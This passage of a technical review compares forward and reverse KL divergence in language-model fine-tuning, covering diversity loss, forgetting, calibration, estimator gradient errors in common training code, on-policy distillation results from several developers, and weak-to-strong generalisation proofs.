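GX-Chen and colleagues first tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. With ordinary rewards, all but one run ended up with a single answer, usually 1, which was more likely before training. With MARA, many runs gave the two answers about equally often and still learned the required format.

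They also trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on open-ended chat requests and scored the answers with a second reward model that was not used in training.

| | Score from the second reward model | Distinct kinds of answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.17 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 |
| RLOO, a similar method | 1.28 | 3.88 |
| RLOO with MARA, reverse KL penalty | 1.45 | 4.14 |
| RLOO with MARA, forward KL penalty | 1.60 | 4.62 |

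The standard errors are about 0.1 for the scores and 0.25 for the number of kinds, so only the version with a forward KL penalty clearly differs from the others. Ordinary training also reduced variety very little here by this measure. In a third test, on designing drug molecules, MARA found 4% to 12% more molecules that passed the threshold, while broader measures of chemical variety stayed about the same.

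The correction carries a risk when the reward is unreliable. Suppose an error in the reward puts a strange text above the threshold, and the reference model would write that text once in a million times. Under the usual target, ordinary good answers with the same reward are still far more likely. MARA's target makes the strange text exactly as likely as the best of those answers, which removes much of the protection that people want from a reference model.

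### Target or training

The two groups disagree less than their conclusions suggest. With right-or-wrong rewards and a weak penalty, both describe the same target, in which correct answers keep their original proportions. Kruszewski and colleagues call this target diverse because it preserves everything the original model could do, while GX-Chen and colleagues call it unimodal if the original model strongly preferred one correct answer.

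They differ on what causes a trained model to lose variety that the original model had, and the right-or-wrong experiments favour an explanation based on training. A model that matched the filtered target would solve every problem that the original model had any chance of solving, so the target can't explain the 11 problems that GRPO lost. The experiment with 1 and 2 also supports this explanation. Most of the collapsed runs settled on 1, which implies that some settled on 2, but the formula never makes the less likely of two equally rewarded answers the more likely one. A likely cause is random drift. When both answers earn the same reward, only the penalty maintains their proportions, and a small β makes the penalty very weak.

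GX-Chen and colleagues have the stronger case when rewards are graded. If the target makes one answer 10^43 times as likely as another, a model that gets close to the target will effectively never produce the second answer, whichever loss is used, including the forward KL.

A direct test would compare the trained model with its target. For right-or-wrong rewards, a researcher can sample from the target by generating answers with the original model and discarding the wrong ones. If the trained model's answers are about as varied as this filtered set, the target explains the loss of variety. If they are less varied, the training process accounts for the difference.

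To find out what goes wrong in training, Kruszewski and colleagues suggest a further experiment that starts with a low α and raises it gradually. If the final model keeps more variety than one trained with a high α throughout, the training path caused the loss of variety. If the two end up the same, the cause is limited capacity, which makes a less varied solution the best one available to the model. Go and colleagues' test with an exactly representable target suggests that both matter, since entropy fell early and recovered only because the model had enough capacity.

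### Forgetting

Fine-tuning can also damage skills unrelated to the new task. Two groups found that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on a fixed set of answers causes more forgetting than reinforcement learning. This might seem surprising, because SFT minimises a forward KL, and if forward KL covers everything, SFT should forget less.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths, science questions and the use of software tools, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. They compared SFT with GRPO, which they used without a KL penalty. For each method they trained dozens of models with different settings, so that they could compare forgetting at the same level of success on the new task. As GRPO improved the language model's new skill, the model's scores on six unrelated tests hardly changed. SFT also improved the new skills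 but worsened old ones, most severely in maths.

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained four Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on following instructions, general knowledge or arithmetic puzzles. They then tested the models' other skills and included two safety tests, because fine-tuning often erodes safety training. GRPO again improved the new skill without a noticeable loss elsewhere. SFT caused more forgetting, both with answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and with correct answers the model itself had written before training. A lower learning rate reduced the forgetting, but then SFT didn't reach the same performance on the new task, even with more passes over the data.

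The groups explain this differently. Shenfeld and colleagues think forgetting depends on how far the model moves from where it started. They measured KL(starting model||trained model) on the new task, which is the opposite order from a KL penalty. This number alone predicted how much a model forgot, whichever method had trained it. A quadratic curve accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96% in a small image experiment. They explain that reinforcement learning moves the model less because each step only reweights outputs the model is already likely to produce.

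Chen and colleagues attribute their result to mode-seeking, which they trace to training on the model's own text. They illustrate this with a target that has an old peak, for existing knowledge, and a new peak, for the new task. If the model is a single Gaussian that starts on the old peak, then by the time it has learned 90% of the new peak, it loses 0.64 of its overlap with the old one under forward KL and 0.70 under reverse KL, so it forgets slightly less under forward KL. If the model has two peaks, it loses 0.12 of the overlap under forward KL, while reverse KL leaves the old peak almost intact. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also explains their result through the two directions of KL.

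The two-peak model resembles a language model more closely, but the simulation doesn't isolate the effect of the loss's direction. Its forward KL runs train only on samples from the new peak, while its reverse KL runs keep sampling from the model's old peak too. With samples from both peaks, matching the whole target would minimize forward KL, since the model can represent the target exactly.

Other results favour the explanation based on distance. In their image experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small network to classify handwritten digits as odd or even, and checked whether it could still recognise clothes. Any digit of the right parity counted as a correct answer, so the network could be fully accurate in many ways. SFT on arbitrary correct labels caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning, while SFT on the correct labels closest to the network's original predictions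 caused less. SFT on the outputs of a network already trained with reinforcement learning did about as well as reinforcement learning itself. All three SFT runs used a forward KL, so the direction of the loss can't explain the differences between them.

Chen and colleagues' own experiments also provide evidence against the KL direction as the explanation for differences in forgetting. GRPO usually caused similarly little forgetting with or without its KL penalty, except in Llama models trained to follow instructions. SFT caused much less forgetting when the model wrote new answers at the start of each pass over the data, which changes the source of the text but keeps the forward KL.

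One result from Chen and colleagues is hard to reconcile with the distance account. They found that fine-tuning a model on its own correct answers, sampled before training began, caused more forgetting than GRPO did. These answers come from the filtered distribution, which has the smallest reverse KL from the starting model of any fully correct distribution, so training on them should cause very little forgetting. The model may have overfitted to a limited set of samples and moved further from the starting model than the filtered distribution is. Measuring how far the fine-tuned models moved would show whether it did.

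Shenfeld and colleagues prove, in a simplified setting, that policy-gradient training finds the successful model closest to the starting model. In the theorem-proving experiments, the closest model that always proves its theorems would keep the original variety of correct proofs, but the model trained with GRPO lost much of that variety. Reinforcement learning may therefore stay closer to its starting point than SFT on other people's answers does, but not as close as it could. A model can keep its unrelated skills and still lose most of its ways of doing the task it trained on.

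### Hallucination and calibration

A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. In *CARE-RFT*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) examined how training a model only on maths problems affects its calibration. They sampled ten answers to each question in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and measured the model's confidence as the share of the ten that gave the most common answer. The calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. For the maths scores in the table, the model had four attempts at each problem.

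| | Maths, % | TruthfulQA, % | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Qwen2.5 3B* | | | |
| Before training | 41.0 | 48.9 | 0.102 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 61.0 | 35.0 | 0.210 |
| GRPO, reverse KL penalty | 51.0 | 48.0 | 0.125 |
| GRPO, modified penalty | 60.0 | 46.5 | 0.132 |
| *Qwen2.5 7B* | | | |
| Before training | 49.8 | 56.4 | 0.089 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 72.4 | 41.2 | 0.145 |
| GRPO, reverse KL penalty | 60.2 | 57.6 | 0.095 |
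| GRPO, modified penalty | 69.9 | 55.7 | 0.086 |

Without a reverse KL penalty, the models got much better at maths and much worse at factual questions. The smaller model's score on a test that includes unanswerable questions also fell from 37.2% to 24.9%, but only to 35.1% with the penalty. Two other training algorithms gave the same pattern. Entropy fell almost to zero in the GRPO run without the penalty and stayed much higher with it. In these experiments, the penalty therefore preserved the model's uncertainty, although reverse KL's reputation for mode-seeking would suggest the opposite. It also cut the improvement in maths by about half.

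Li and colleagues attribute the problem to the reward treating every token in an answer alike. A right answer reinforces any flawed steps that led to it, and a wrong answer discourages any sound ones. They tested this by training the smaller model on one kind of answer at a time. Training on only correct answers made the model overconfident and raised its calibration error to 0.190. Training on only incorrect answers made it unsure even of answers it had right and raised the error to 0.242. The penalty reduced these errors to 0.142 and 0.171, because it gives each token its own signal.

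Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern with DPO. Calibration error grew during training under all the penalties they tried, and a larger β limited the increase. They also prove that fine-tuning can raise the expected calibration error by at most the average of 2√(2 KL) over prompts, where KL is computed separately for each prompt. The theorem supports staying close to a well-calibrated model, but the bound is too loose to use as a guarantee because it reaches 1, the largest possible calibration error, at 0.125 nats.

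The modified penalty in the table compares the model q with a mixture of itself and the reference model:

KL(q || 0.8 q + 0.2 q₀).

The mixture always gives a token at least 80% of the model's own probability, so the penalty can't exceed log(1/0.8), or 0.22 nats per token. By comparison, the ordinary penalty is 13.8 nats if the model always chooses a token that the reference model gives a probability of one in a million. Li and colleagues argue that this cap lets the model learn unfamiliar steps that earn rewards, while the penalty still strongly discourages lowering the probability of tokens that the reference model favours. That effect appears in the weight on each token's gradient, not in the total penalty, which stays capped.

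The modified penalty recovered nearly all the gains in maths while keeping most of the benefit for calibration. It's not clear that the penalty's shape is the reason. Li and colleagues set β to 0.04 for both penalties, but close to the reference model the modified one is only (1 − 0.8)², or 1/25, as strong as the ordinary one. An ordinary reverse KL penalty with β = 0.0016 would be equally strong near the start of training. If it gave the same results, the ordinary penalty at β = 0.04 was simply too strong.

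## Real training runs: what the code computes and what developers report

In a real training run, the code has to estimate the KL penalty from the tokens the model sampled. Several widely used programs estimate its value correctly but train the model with the gradient of a different divergence.

### Three estimates of one divergence

Take one sampled token, and let r be its probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the model in training. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, describes estimates of the reverse KL that need only this ratio. Programmers know them as k1, k2 and k3:

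k1 = −log r

k2 = (log r)²/2

k3 = r − 1 − log r

If the model gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the reference gives it 0.25, the three estimates are 0.69, 0.24 and 0.19. The table also includes a second token, B, with a probability of 0.5 under the model and 0.75 under the reference. The true reverse KL over these two tokens is 0.144 nats.

| | Token A | Token B | Average | Standard deviation |
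|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.69 | −0.41 | 0.144 | 0.55 |
| k2 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.161 | 0.08 |
| k3 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.144 | 0.05 |

k1 is the plain log-ratio estimate, with its usual noise. k3 adds r − 1, which averages to zero over the model's own samples, so the average stays correct while most of the noise cancels. k2 has little noise, but its average is slightly off. For monitoring a training run, k3 is clearly the best of the three here.

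### The right value with the wrong gradient

The gradient of the average has two parts, because changing the model changes both the estimate for each token and how often the model samples it. For any estimate k,

∇E_q[k] = E_q[∇k] + E_q[k ∇log q].

Adding k to the loss and differentiating it gives only the first part of the gradient, because the software treats the samples as fixed. Adding k to the reward as a fixed number gives only the second part.

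Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, work out the first part for each estimate:

∇k1 = ∇log q, which averages to zero, as in the faulty distillation code that Zucchet and Linderman describe.

∇k2 = −log r ∇log q, which averages to the gradient of the reverse KL.

The gradient of k3 is (1 − r) ∇log q, where r is the reference's probability divided by the model's. Averaged over the model's samples, this gradient is −E_q[r ∇log q], which equals −E_q₀[∇log q], the gradient of the forward KL.

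So k2, the only one of the three with a biased value, is the only one that gives the intended gradient when differentiated. (Tang and Munos call KL(reference||model) the "reverse" KL, so their wording is the opposite of the usage here.)

The next table shows how each method would change token A's score in the example above and in a second case, where the model has almost stopped producing a token that the reference uses half the time.

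| Method | Average gradient | Model 50%, reference 25% | Model 0.1%, reference 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 in the loss | Zero | 0 | 0 |
| k2 in the loss, or k1 in the reward | Reverse KL | −0.27 | +0.007 |
| k3 in the loss | Forward KL | −0.25 | +0.50 |
| k3 in the reward | Reverse KL minus forward KL | −0.02 | −0.49 |

Standard GRPO puts k3 in the loss, so its penalty is a forward KL penalty, although the papers and logs report a reverse KL. The best possible model under that penalty is the one GX-Chen and colleagues derived for forward KL penalties, not the tilted distribution. Tang and Munos confirmed this in a toy problem with 100 possible outputs, where training with k3 converged to the forward KL optimum. If the GRPO runs in *CARE-RFT* used the standard loss, the "reverse KL penalty" that preserved calibration there was a forward KL penalty.

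Even that description is inaccurate for whole responses, because the prefixes come from the model, not the reference. Tang and Munos point out that the result isn't the gradient of any standard sequence-level divergence.

In the last row of the table, the model samples a token it has almost dropped. Here r is 500 and k3 is 493, so the code imposes a huge penalty for using a token that is much more probable under the reference model. This is worse than a mislabelled penalty because it pushes the model further from the reference.

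### What the mistakes cost

Tang and Munos found k3 in the loss in published pseudocode for GRPO, and similar problems in two open-source libraries, TRL and Open Instruct. To see whether this mattered, they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on maths problems and plotted the reward against the KL divergence from the reference. Using k1 in the loss, which applies no penalty, achieved the least reward for a given divergence. Using k3 in the loss and using the correct gradient gave similar curves. Tang and Munos suspect this is because the model stayed close to the reference, where the two directions of KL nearly agree.

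The difference was much larger in distillation, where student and teacher start far apart. With a 70-billion-parameter teacher and an 8-billion-parameter student, the correct gradient steadily lowered the reverse KL, while k3 in the loss made little progress. Measuring by reverse KL favours the correct gradient, because k3 in the loss trains the student on the forward KL instead. Still, someone who used k3 in the loss to minimise the reverse KL would fail to do so.

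Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested all four placements of k1 and k3 on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, again with maths. Putting k3 in the reward made training collapse partly or completely at every penalty strength they tried, as expected from the last row of the table. Putting k1 in the loss should have the same effect as no penalty because its gradient averages zero, but the gradient still adds noise, and three of the four Llama runs became unstable.

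Training was stable with the two remaining placements, k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss. At β = 0.05, Qwen's scores with k1 in the reward were 6% higher on maths and 19% higher on college science questions, in relative terms, than with k3 in the loss. Llama's were 16% and 4% higher. Shah and colleagues therefore recommend k1 in the reward as the default.

This comparison holds β fixed, though, and the same β can restrain the model by very different amounts under the two methods. Putting k1 in the reward also makes each token's update depend on the divergence of later tokens, which putting k3 in the loss does not. Shah and colleagues found that lower values of β gave better scores, so whichever method restrained the model less would tend to look better. Comparing the two at the same measured divergence, as Tang and Munos did for training reward, would remove that ambiguity.

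Another problem with k3 is that r has no upper limit, so a rare token can dominate the gradient, as the nearly dropped token does with its weight of 500. *CPGD* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2025) says the estimate may be numerically unstable and uses a replacement that caps the ratio.

k3 also estimates the KL only if the tokens come from the current model. In asynchronous training, where one set of machines writes responses while another updates the model, the text always comes from a slightly older version. The documentation for PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* warns that on such text the result is still a nonnegative divergence but no longer estimates the KL in either direction. Shah and colleagues nevertheless found that k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss both stabilised asynchronous runs that were unstable without a penalty.

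Newer software leaves some of these choices to the user. According to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026), one setting in the verl library selects the KL estimate and another selects whether to differentiate it directly or use it as a reward. Unless the library blocks the combination, a user could choose k1, differentiate it directly, and train on pure noise while the logged KL looked normal.

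### Large runs without a KL penalty

Some of the largest reinforcement learning runs now avoid this problem because they omit the KL penalty. Lambert's *Lecture 10* describes the change. The first project to train language models with RLHF set a target for the KL divergence and adjusted β by up to 2% per step to stay near it. Later developers mostly used a small fixed β. In 2026, the developers of GLM-5 removed the penalty to speed up learning, and the recipes for the Kimi models from K2 to K3 have neither a penalty nor a reference model.

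Lambert's group measured the trade-off when training an agent to use a computer terminal. A small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they set β to zero. He thinks the more urgent problem in long tasks with many tool calls is that the text-generation and training software assign slightly different probabilities to the same tokens. Developers now tend to skip tokens where that difference is large.

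The theorems about reward training with a KL penalty don't apply to a run with β = 0, because it has no tilted distribution as its target. For these developers, the reverse KL now matters mostly in on-policy distillation.

### Shortcuts in distillation

In on-policy distillation, the exact reverse KL at one position is a sum over the whole vocabulary. For a response of 10,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, the teacher would have to supply a billion probabilities. Many implementations retrieve only the probability of each token the student sampled, 10,000 in total. They use each sampled token's log-ratio as its reward, which gives the right gradient at each position on average but makes individual updates noisy.

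*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that this noise often makes training unstable, so the developers compute the full sum. To avoid storing the probabilities, they save each teacher's last internal state at every position and recompute the probabilities from it when needed. They also sort the training examples by teacher so that each device holds only one teacher's output layer in memory at a time.

A compromise that uses fewer computing resources is to keep only the k most likely tokens. Hugging Face's *distilling 100b models 40x faster with trl* explains that forward KL uses the teacher's top tokens and reverse KL uses the student's, because each divergence weights tokens by their probability under the distribution that comes first.

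Truncation can hide the mistakes that the reverse KL should penalize. Suppose the teacher gives two good answers and a bad one probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, and the student gives them 0.35, 0.34 and 0.31. The reverse KL is 0.82 nats, nearly all of it due to the bad answer. If the code keeps only the student's top two answers and rescales both distributions, the divergence falls below 0.0001 nats. Counting all the discarded tokens as one extra category would fix this example. Real training runs keep more tokens and so leave out less probability, but the risk remains if the student spreads a lot of probability over many unlikely tokens.

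Computing the reverse KL over only the student's top tokens also removes its already weak push towards an answer to which the student now gives very little probability. Sampling a single token instead leaves a small chance of drawing that answer.

The last common shortcut is to ignore how an early token affects the ones after it. When distilling the 70-billion-parameter model into the 8-billion-parameter one, Tang and Munos lowered the sequence-level KL faster by including those effects, particularly after reducing the noise. Other practitioners have seen no benefit on the tasks they care about. The full gradient, which includes those effects, also brings back the incentive for short replies that Gu and colleagues encountered.

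### The Thinking Machines account

Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (Kevin Lu and colleagues, October 2025) is the most detailed public description of the method in practice. It starts from ordinary reinforcement learning code with a KL penalty, replaces the reference model with the teacher, and uses the log-ratio as the only reward. The teacher scores a whole response in a single pass. Each token gets credit or blame only for its own log-ratio, because including those of later tokens did not improve results.

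One of their examples is a trick question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan, which the student treats as plain arithmetic. The teacher's scores penalise the tokens that begin the wrong line of reasoning, but not the wrong final answer, which is predictable from the preceding tokens.

Thinking Machines Lab calls this reward "unhackable", meaning that a low KL always corresponds to behaviour that is likely under the teacher. This guarantee is narrower than the word suggests, because the repetitive students in *MiniLLM* also scored well under their teachers, and a student can only be as well-behaved as its teacher.

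For the main test, they first trained Qwen3-8B-Base on 400,000 prompts with answers written by a stronger model, after which it scored 60% on AIME 2024, a maths competition. On-policy distillation then raised the score to 70% in about 150 steps. Extrapolating from the first stage, they estimated that supervised training alone would need about 2 million prompts to reach 70%.

| Extra training from 60% to about 70% | Teacher's compute, in operations | Student's compute |
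|---|---|---|
| More supervised training (extrapolated) | 3.4 × 10²¹ | 1.5 × 10²¹ |
| On-policy distillation | 8.4 × 10¹⁹ | 8.2 × 10¹⁹ |

The saving is about ninefold if the teacher's answers for supervised training already exist, and about thirtyfold if someone has to generate them. Nobody ran the larger supervised training run, so both figures assume the trend continues. The competition has only 30 problems, so a difference of ten percentage points is three problems.

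Qwen3's developers compared on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning, and Lu and colleagues quote their results. The student initially scored 55.0% on AIME 2024. Reinforcement learning raised its score to 67.6% using 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% using 1,800.

Thinking Machines also trained the 8-billion-parameter base model with reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then distilled the result back into the original base model. The student matched the teacher in fewer than 10 steps, and Thinking Machines estimates that it used 50 to 100 times less compute than the reinforcement learning run. But that run had already produced the teacher, so a developer without a suitable teacher would also have to count the compute needed to make one.

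### Recovering assistant behaviour

In the experiment most relevant to alignment, Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on their company's internal documents, which taught it new facts but damaged its ability to follow instructions. They then distilled the original Qwen3-8B into this model, using general chat prompts unrelated to the documents.

| | Questions about the documents, % | Following instructions, % |
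|---|---|---|
| Original model | 18 | 85 |
| After training on documents only | 43 | 45 |
| After training on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36 | 79 |
| The same, after on-policy distillation | 41 | 83 |

Distillation recovered most of the lost behaviour. The score for the new knowledge also rose, even though the teacher knew almost nothing about the documents. Perhaps the model already knew more of the facts than it could express before it got better at answering questions.

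The 30% of chat data also came from the original model, so in that stage the trainers were already applying a forward KL towards the same teacher. They did not test a forward KL on the student's own text, so it is unclear how much of the further recovery is due to the direction of the KL. The source of the text also seems to matter, because Qwen3-32B got worse at following instructions when they trained it on its own earlier outputs with ordinary supervised training. Their explanation is that each finite batch differs slightly from the model's true distribution, and that once training changes the model, its old outputs no longer represent its current distribution.

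### Reports from large developers

Several developers of large models now use on-policy distillation late in training, usually to combine the skills of specialised models.

| Model | Loss on the student's own text | Teachers | Stage | Reported result or aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, smaller models | KL, direction unclear | A larger Qwen3 model | After ordinary distillation | AIME 2024 from 55.0% to 74.4% |
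| MiMo-V2-Flash | Reverse KL, sampled token | One per field, total not given | Last of three | AIME 2025 from 89.3% to 94.1% |
| GLM-5 | Reverse KL, sampled token | Final models of earlier stages | Last | To recover skills lost between stages |
| DeepSeek-V4 | Reverse KL, full vocabulary | More than ten | After training the specialists | To merge their skills |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Token-level, direction unclear | More than ten | After pretraining | Not given |

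The entries for Qwen3 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra rely partly on Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026). It describes Qwen3's student models as aligning their logits (the scores that are converted into probabilities) with the teacher's, which would fit either direction of KL.

The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) has the most informative results. Xiaomi used reinforcement learning to train specialist models in fields such as coding, web search, maths and safety, then used them as teachers. During distillation, each prompt went to the teacher for its field. In some fields, the best available teacher was a copy of the student from before distillation.

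| | Before | Best teacher | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (maths) | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| HMMT 2025 (maths) | 76.9 | 82.6 | 84.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repair) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| BrowseComp (web search) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 90.1 | 90.1 | 86.2 |

The student matched or nearly matched its teachers in maths and programming but closed only about a third of the gap in web search. Where it scored higher than the teacher, the gain may not come from distillation, because the developers add an ordinary reward for correct answers by default. Reverse KL could have caused the drop in creative writing by narrowing the model's style, but a different creative-writing teacher or mix of prompts could also explain it. The before-and-after comparison includes no safety test, although safety was one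 of the fields with its own specialist.

*GLM-5* (2026) uses the method to restore what the model gradually loses as it is trained for one goal after another. In the last stage, the developers distil from the final models of the previous stages, using those stages' prompts. This partly makes up for the KL penalty, which they had dropped during reinforcement learning, but it can restore a behaviour only if the prompts call for it.

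*DeepSeek-V4* describes the largest application. The largest student has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active for each token. Distillation entirely replaced the stage in which the previous model learned many tasks at once through reinforcement learning. The loss is a weighted sum of the reverse KLs from all the teachers. If every teacher scored every response, the student would learn their geometric average, but the developers describe the student as learning from the expert relevant to the task. They write that the method avoids the loss of performance common in mixed reinforcement learning, but their description includes no comparison with the stage it replaced.

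*Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* proposes using all the teachers for each prompt instead of assigning it to one. If the teachers agree on whether a token should become more or less likely, the student follows them. If they disagree, the student follows the relevant specialist unless another teacher strongly disagrees, in which case it skips the token. This did better than single-teacher assignment in both maths and code.

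Results from smaller projects are more mixed. In *Reference-Free Post-Training of Open Large Language Models for Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026), student models trained with a sampled reverse KL against a 12-billion-parameter translation model came close to same-size models that had gone through the full training, but did not consistently match them. LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (July 2026) described a Qwen3.5 model that learned from a teacher to reason more briefly, without any task reward and with no loss of performance.

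### Why these reports can't settle the choice of loss

A developer who switches to on-policy distillation changes the loss, the source of the text, the amount of feedback and often the teachers. To isolate the effect of the reverse KL, someone would have to compare it with a forward KL using the same teachers and prompts, and neither the MiMo nor the DeepSeek developers describe such a comparison. The finding that a reward of +1 or −1 works about as well as the reverse KL suggests that the exact loss may matter little for benchmark scores.

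In *OnlineQAT*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) compressed a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to three bits per weight, then used on-policy distillation from the uncompressed model to recover the lost performance. The average score over six tests was 57.3, compared with 54.4 for the best earlier method, which used forward KL on fixed answers. They state that this comparison can't separate the effect of KL direction from the effect of the text's source. Most of the improvement comes from one multiple-choice science test, where the score rose from 18.2% to 29.3%. Random guessing would give 25%, so the earlier method's model was probably failing to produce usable answers.

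Final benchmark scores also don't show effects that appear only in later training. MiMo's developers suggest putting distilled students back through reinforcement learning to produce better teachers. But Zhao and colleagues found that a reverse KL student's score on a maths test fell from about 45% to 36% during reinforcement learning, while a forward KL student's score rose from about 40% to 45%.

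DeepSeek could compare forward and reverse KL with little extra work. Its code already reconstructs the teacher's and student's full distributions at every position, so switching to the forward KL would mean changing one formula. Developers who only have the probabilities of sampled tokens could differentiate k3, which gives the forward KL gradient on average, if they could control the noise from rare tokens. Both groups would also need to measure how varied the answers are and whether the model still refuses harmful requests, since a student can get worse at both while keeping its maths score.

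## Safety experiments: weak supervision, trained refusals and inherited misbehaviour

Maths and coding scores are weak evidence of whether a model refuses dangerous requests or copies its teacher's faults. Several groups have directly tested forward or reverse KL on safety questions like these. The work with the most theory behind it concerns a student more capable than its supervisor.

### Learning from a weaker supervisor

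If AI systems become better than people at some tasks, people will have to train them with feedback that is sometimes wrong. Burns and colleagues (2023) devised a way to study this without a superhuman model. A small model learns a task from correct labels and then labels new examples, making some mistakes. A larger model trains on those labels and often becomes more accurate than the small one, an effect called weak-to-strong generalisation.

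These experiments usually use the forward KL from the supervisor's probabilities as the loss. In *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue for the reverse KL, which is mode-seeking, over the mass-covering forward KL, because they expect a weak supervisor's small probabilities to be the least reliable.

They also prove a guarantee. Write t for the true probabilities, w for the weak supervisor's and s for the student's, with every divergence averaged over inputs. If the student minimises KL(s||w), then under two assumptions

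KL(t||s) ≤ KL(t||w) − KL(s||w).

KL(t||s) is the student's error and KL(t||w) is the supervisor's, so the student's error is smaller than the supervisor's by at least the amount they disagree. This assumes that the student could represent the truth and that its possible predictions form a convex set, meaning that a mixture of any two of them is also possible.

The proof starts by splitting the supervisor's error:

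KL(t||w) = KL(t||s) + KL(s||w) + Σ (t − s) log(s/w).

The theorem follows if the last term is never negative. Moving the student a small step ε towards the truth gives the mixture s + ε(t − s), which is available because of convexity. The derivative of the student's loss at ε = 0 is that last term, and it can't be negative because the student already minimises this loss.

The result resembles Pythagoras' theorem. In ordinary geometry, the line from an outside point to the nearest point of a convex set makes an angle of at least 90 degrees with the line from that nearest point to any other point of the set, so squared distances satisfy the same inequality.

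For example, suppose the student has to give the same probability on two inputs. The correct probability is 70% on both, and the supervisor gives 90% on one and 50% on the other. Reverse KL leads the student to 75%, the geometric average, while forward KL would give 70%. With reverse KL, the supervisor's error is 0.118 nats and the disagreement is 0.112, so the student's error can be at most 0.006, and it equals that bound. The student does better than the supervisor because it can't reproduce the supervisor's mistakes. A student flexible enough to copy the supervisor perfectly would have zero disagreement and no guaranteed gain.

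### Why a softmax layer breaks the guarantee

The convexity assumption is a problem for real classifiers. Yao and colleagues justify it for a student that trains only its last layer by proving that linear functions form a convex set. But a classifier passes its linear scores through a softmax, and the average of two softmax predictions is usually not the softmax of any linear score.

The guarantee can then fail badly. Suppose a student has one parameter, a, and its log-odds are a on one input and 3a on another. The true probability is 50% on both, so a = 0 would be perfect.

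| | First input | Second input | Average error, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Supervisor | 99% | 50% | 0.81 |
| Student, forward KL | 55% | 65% | 0.025 |
| Student, reverse KL | 99% | 99.9999% | 3.90 |

The reverse KL student is much worse than its supervisor. Under reverse KL, the student's loss is at most 0.69 nats when it is certain and the supervisor gives 50%, but 1.61 nats when it gives 50% and the supervisor gives 99%. The loss is therefore lowest when the student is certain about both inputs. No more accurate solution is a local minimum, so even a student that starts at the correct answer would move away from it.

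For a softmax layer on fixed features, forward KL is the loss with a Pythagorean result. If the student minimises KL(w||s) and could represent the truth, then

KL(s||t) = KL(w||t) − KL(w||s).

When forward KL is minimised, any score linear in the features has the same average under the student's predictions as under the supervisor's. The difference between the student's scores and the true scores is also linear, so the leftover term is zero. This result measures error in the opposite order, KL(s||t), so the two guarantees aren't directly comparable. Still, for the kind of layer that classifiers use, the geometry favours forward KL. Yao and colleagues could not extend their proof to forward KL, but their proof was for convex sets of predictions.

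Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025) independently proved a similar theorem in *Relating misfit to gain in weak-to-strong generalization beyond the squared loss*. As Yao and colleagues describe it, the paper relaxes the convexity assumption by letting the student use mixtures of several functions of its features. This makes the argument valid for a student that averages the outputs of several softmax layers, but people don't normally build students that way. Yao and colleagues instead relax the other assumption. If the student can only get close to the truth and trains on n examples, their bound has extra error terms that shrink as the best possible student improves and as n grows.

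They also give a version for reverse cross-entropy, which is the reverse KL without its entropy term. This version contains an extra log k, where k is the number of classes. Even for two classes, where they describe the extra term as negligible, it is 0.69 nats, the loss from guessing at random, so this version does not guarantee any improvement over a reasonably good supervisor.

### What the weak supervision experiments found

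Yao and colleagues trained models to predict which of two chatbot answers is better. They used two datasets, one on harmlessness and one on helpfulness, each with 4,000 correctly labelled examples, 4,000 for the weak supervisor to label and 4,000 for testing. They used four sizes of GPT-2 and four of Pythia (70 million to 1 billion parameters), which gives 12 combinations of supervisor, student and dataset in each family.

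With GPT-2, reverse KL produced a more accurate student than forward KL in all 12 combinations, averaged over three runs, and reverse cross-entropy matched or beat ordinary cross-entropy in 10. With Pythia, the reverse losses did better in only 7 of 12. The researchers suggest that Pythia supervisors make fewer errors, so a better loss has less to correct. Students trained with the reverse losses matched or beat their supervisors in 10 of 12 combinations with GPT-2, and beat them in 10 of 12 with Pythia.

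The explanation about unreliable small probabilities hardly applies to these experiments. There are only two possible answers, so the probability of one fixes the probability of the other, and there are no minor alternatives to ignore. The losses differ in how they weight the labels. For a student that starts at 50%, a label of 60% produces a gradient of about 0.10 on the student's score under either loss. A label of 99% produces a gradient of 0.49 under forward KL and 1.15 under reverse KL. A student trained with reverse KL therefore learns relatively more from confident labels, which helps if those are more often right.

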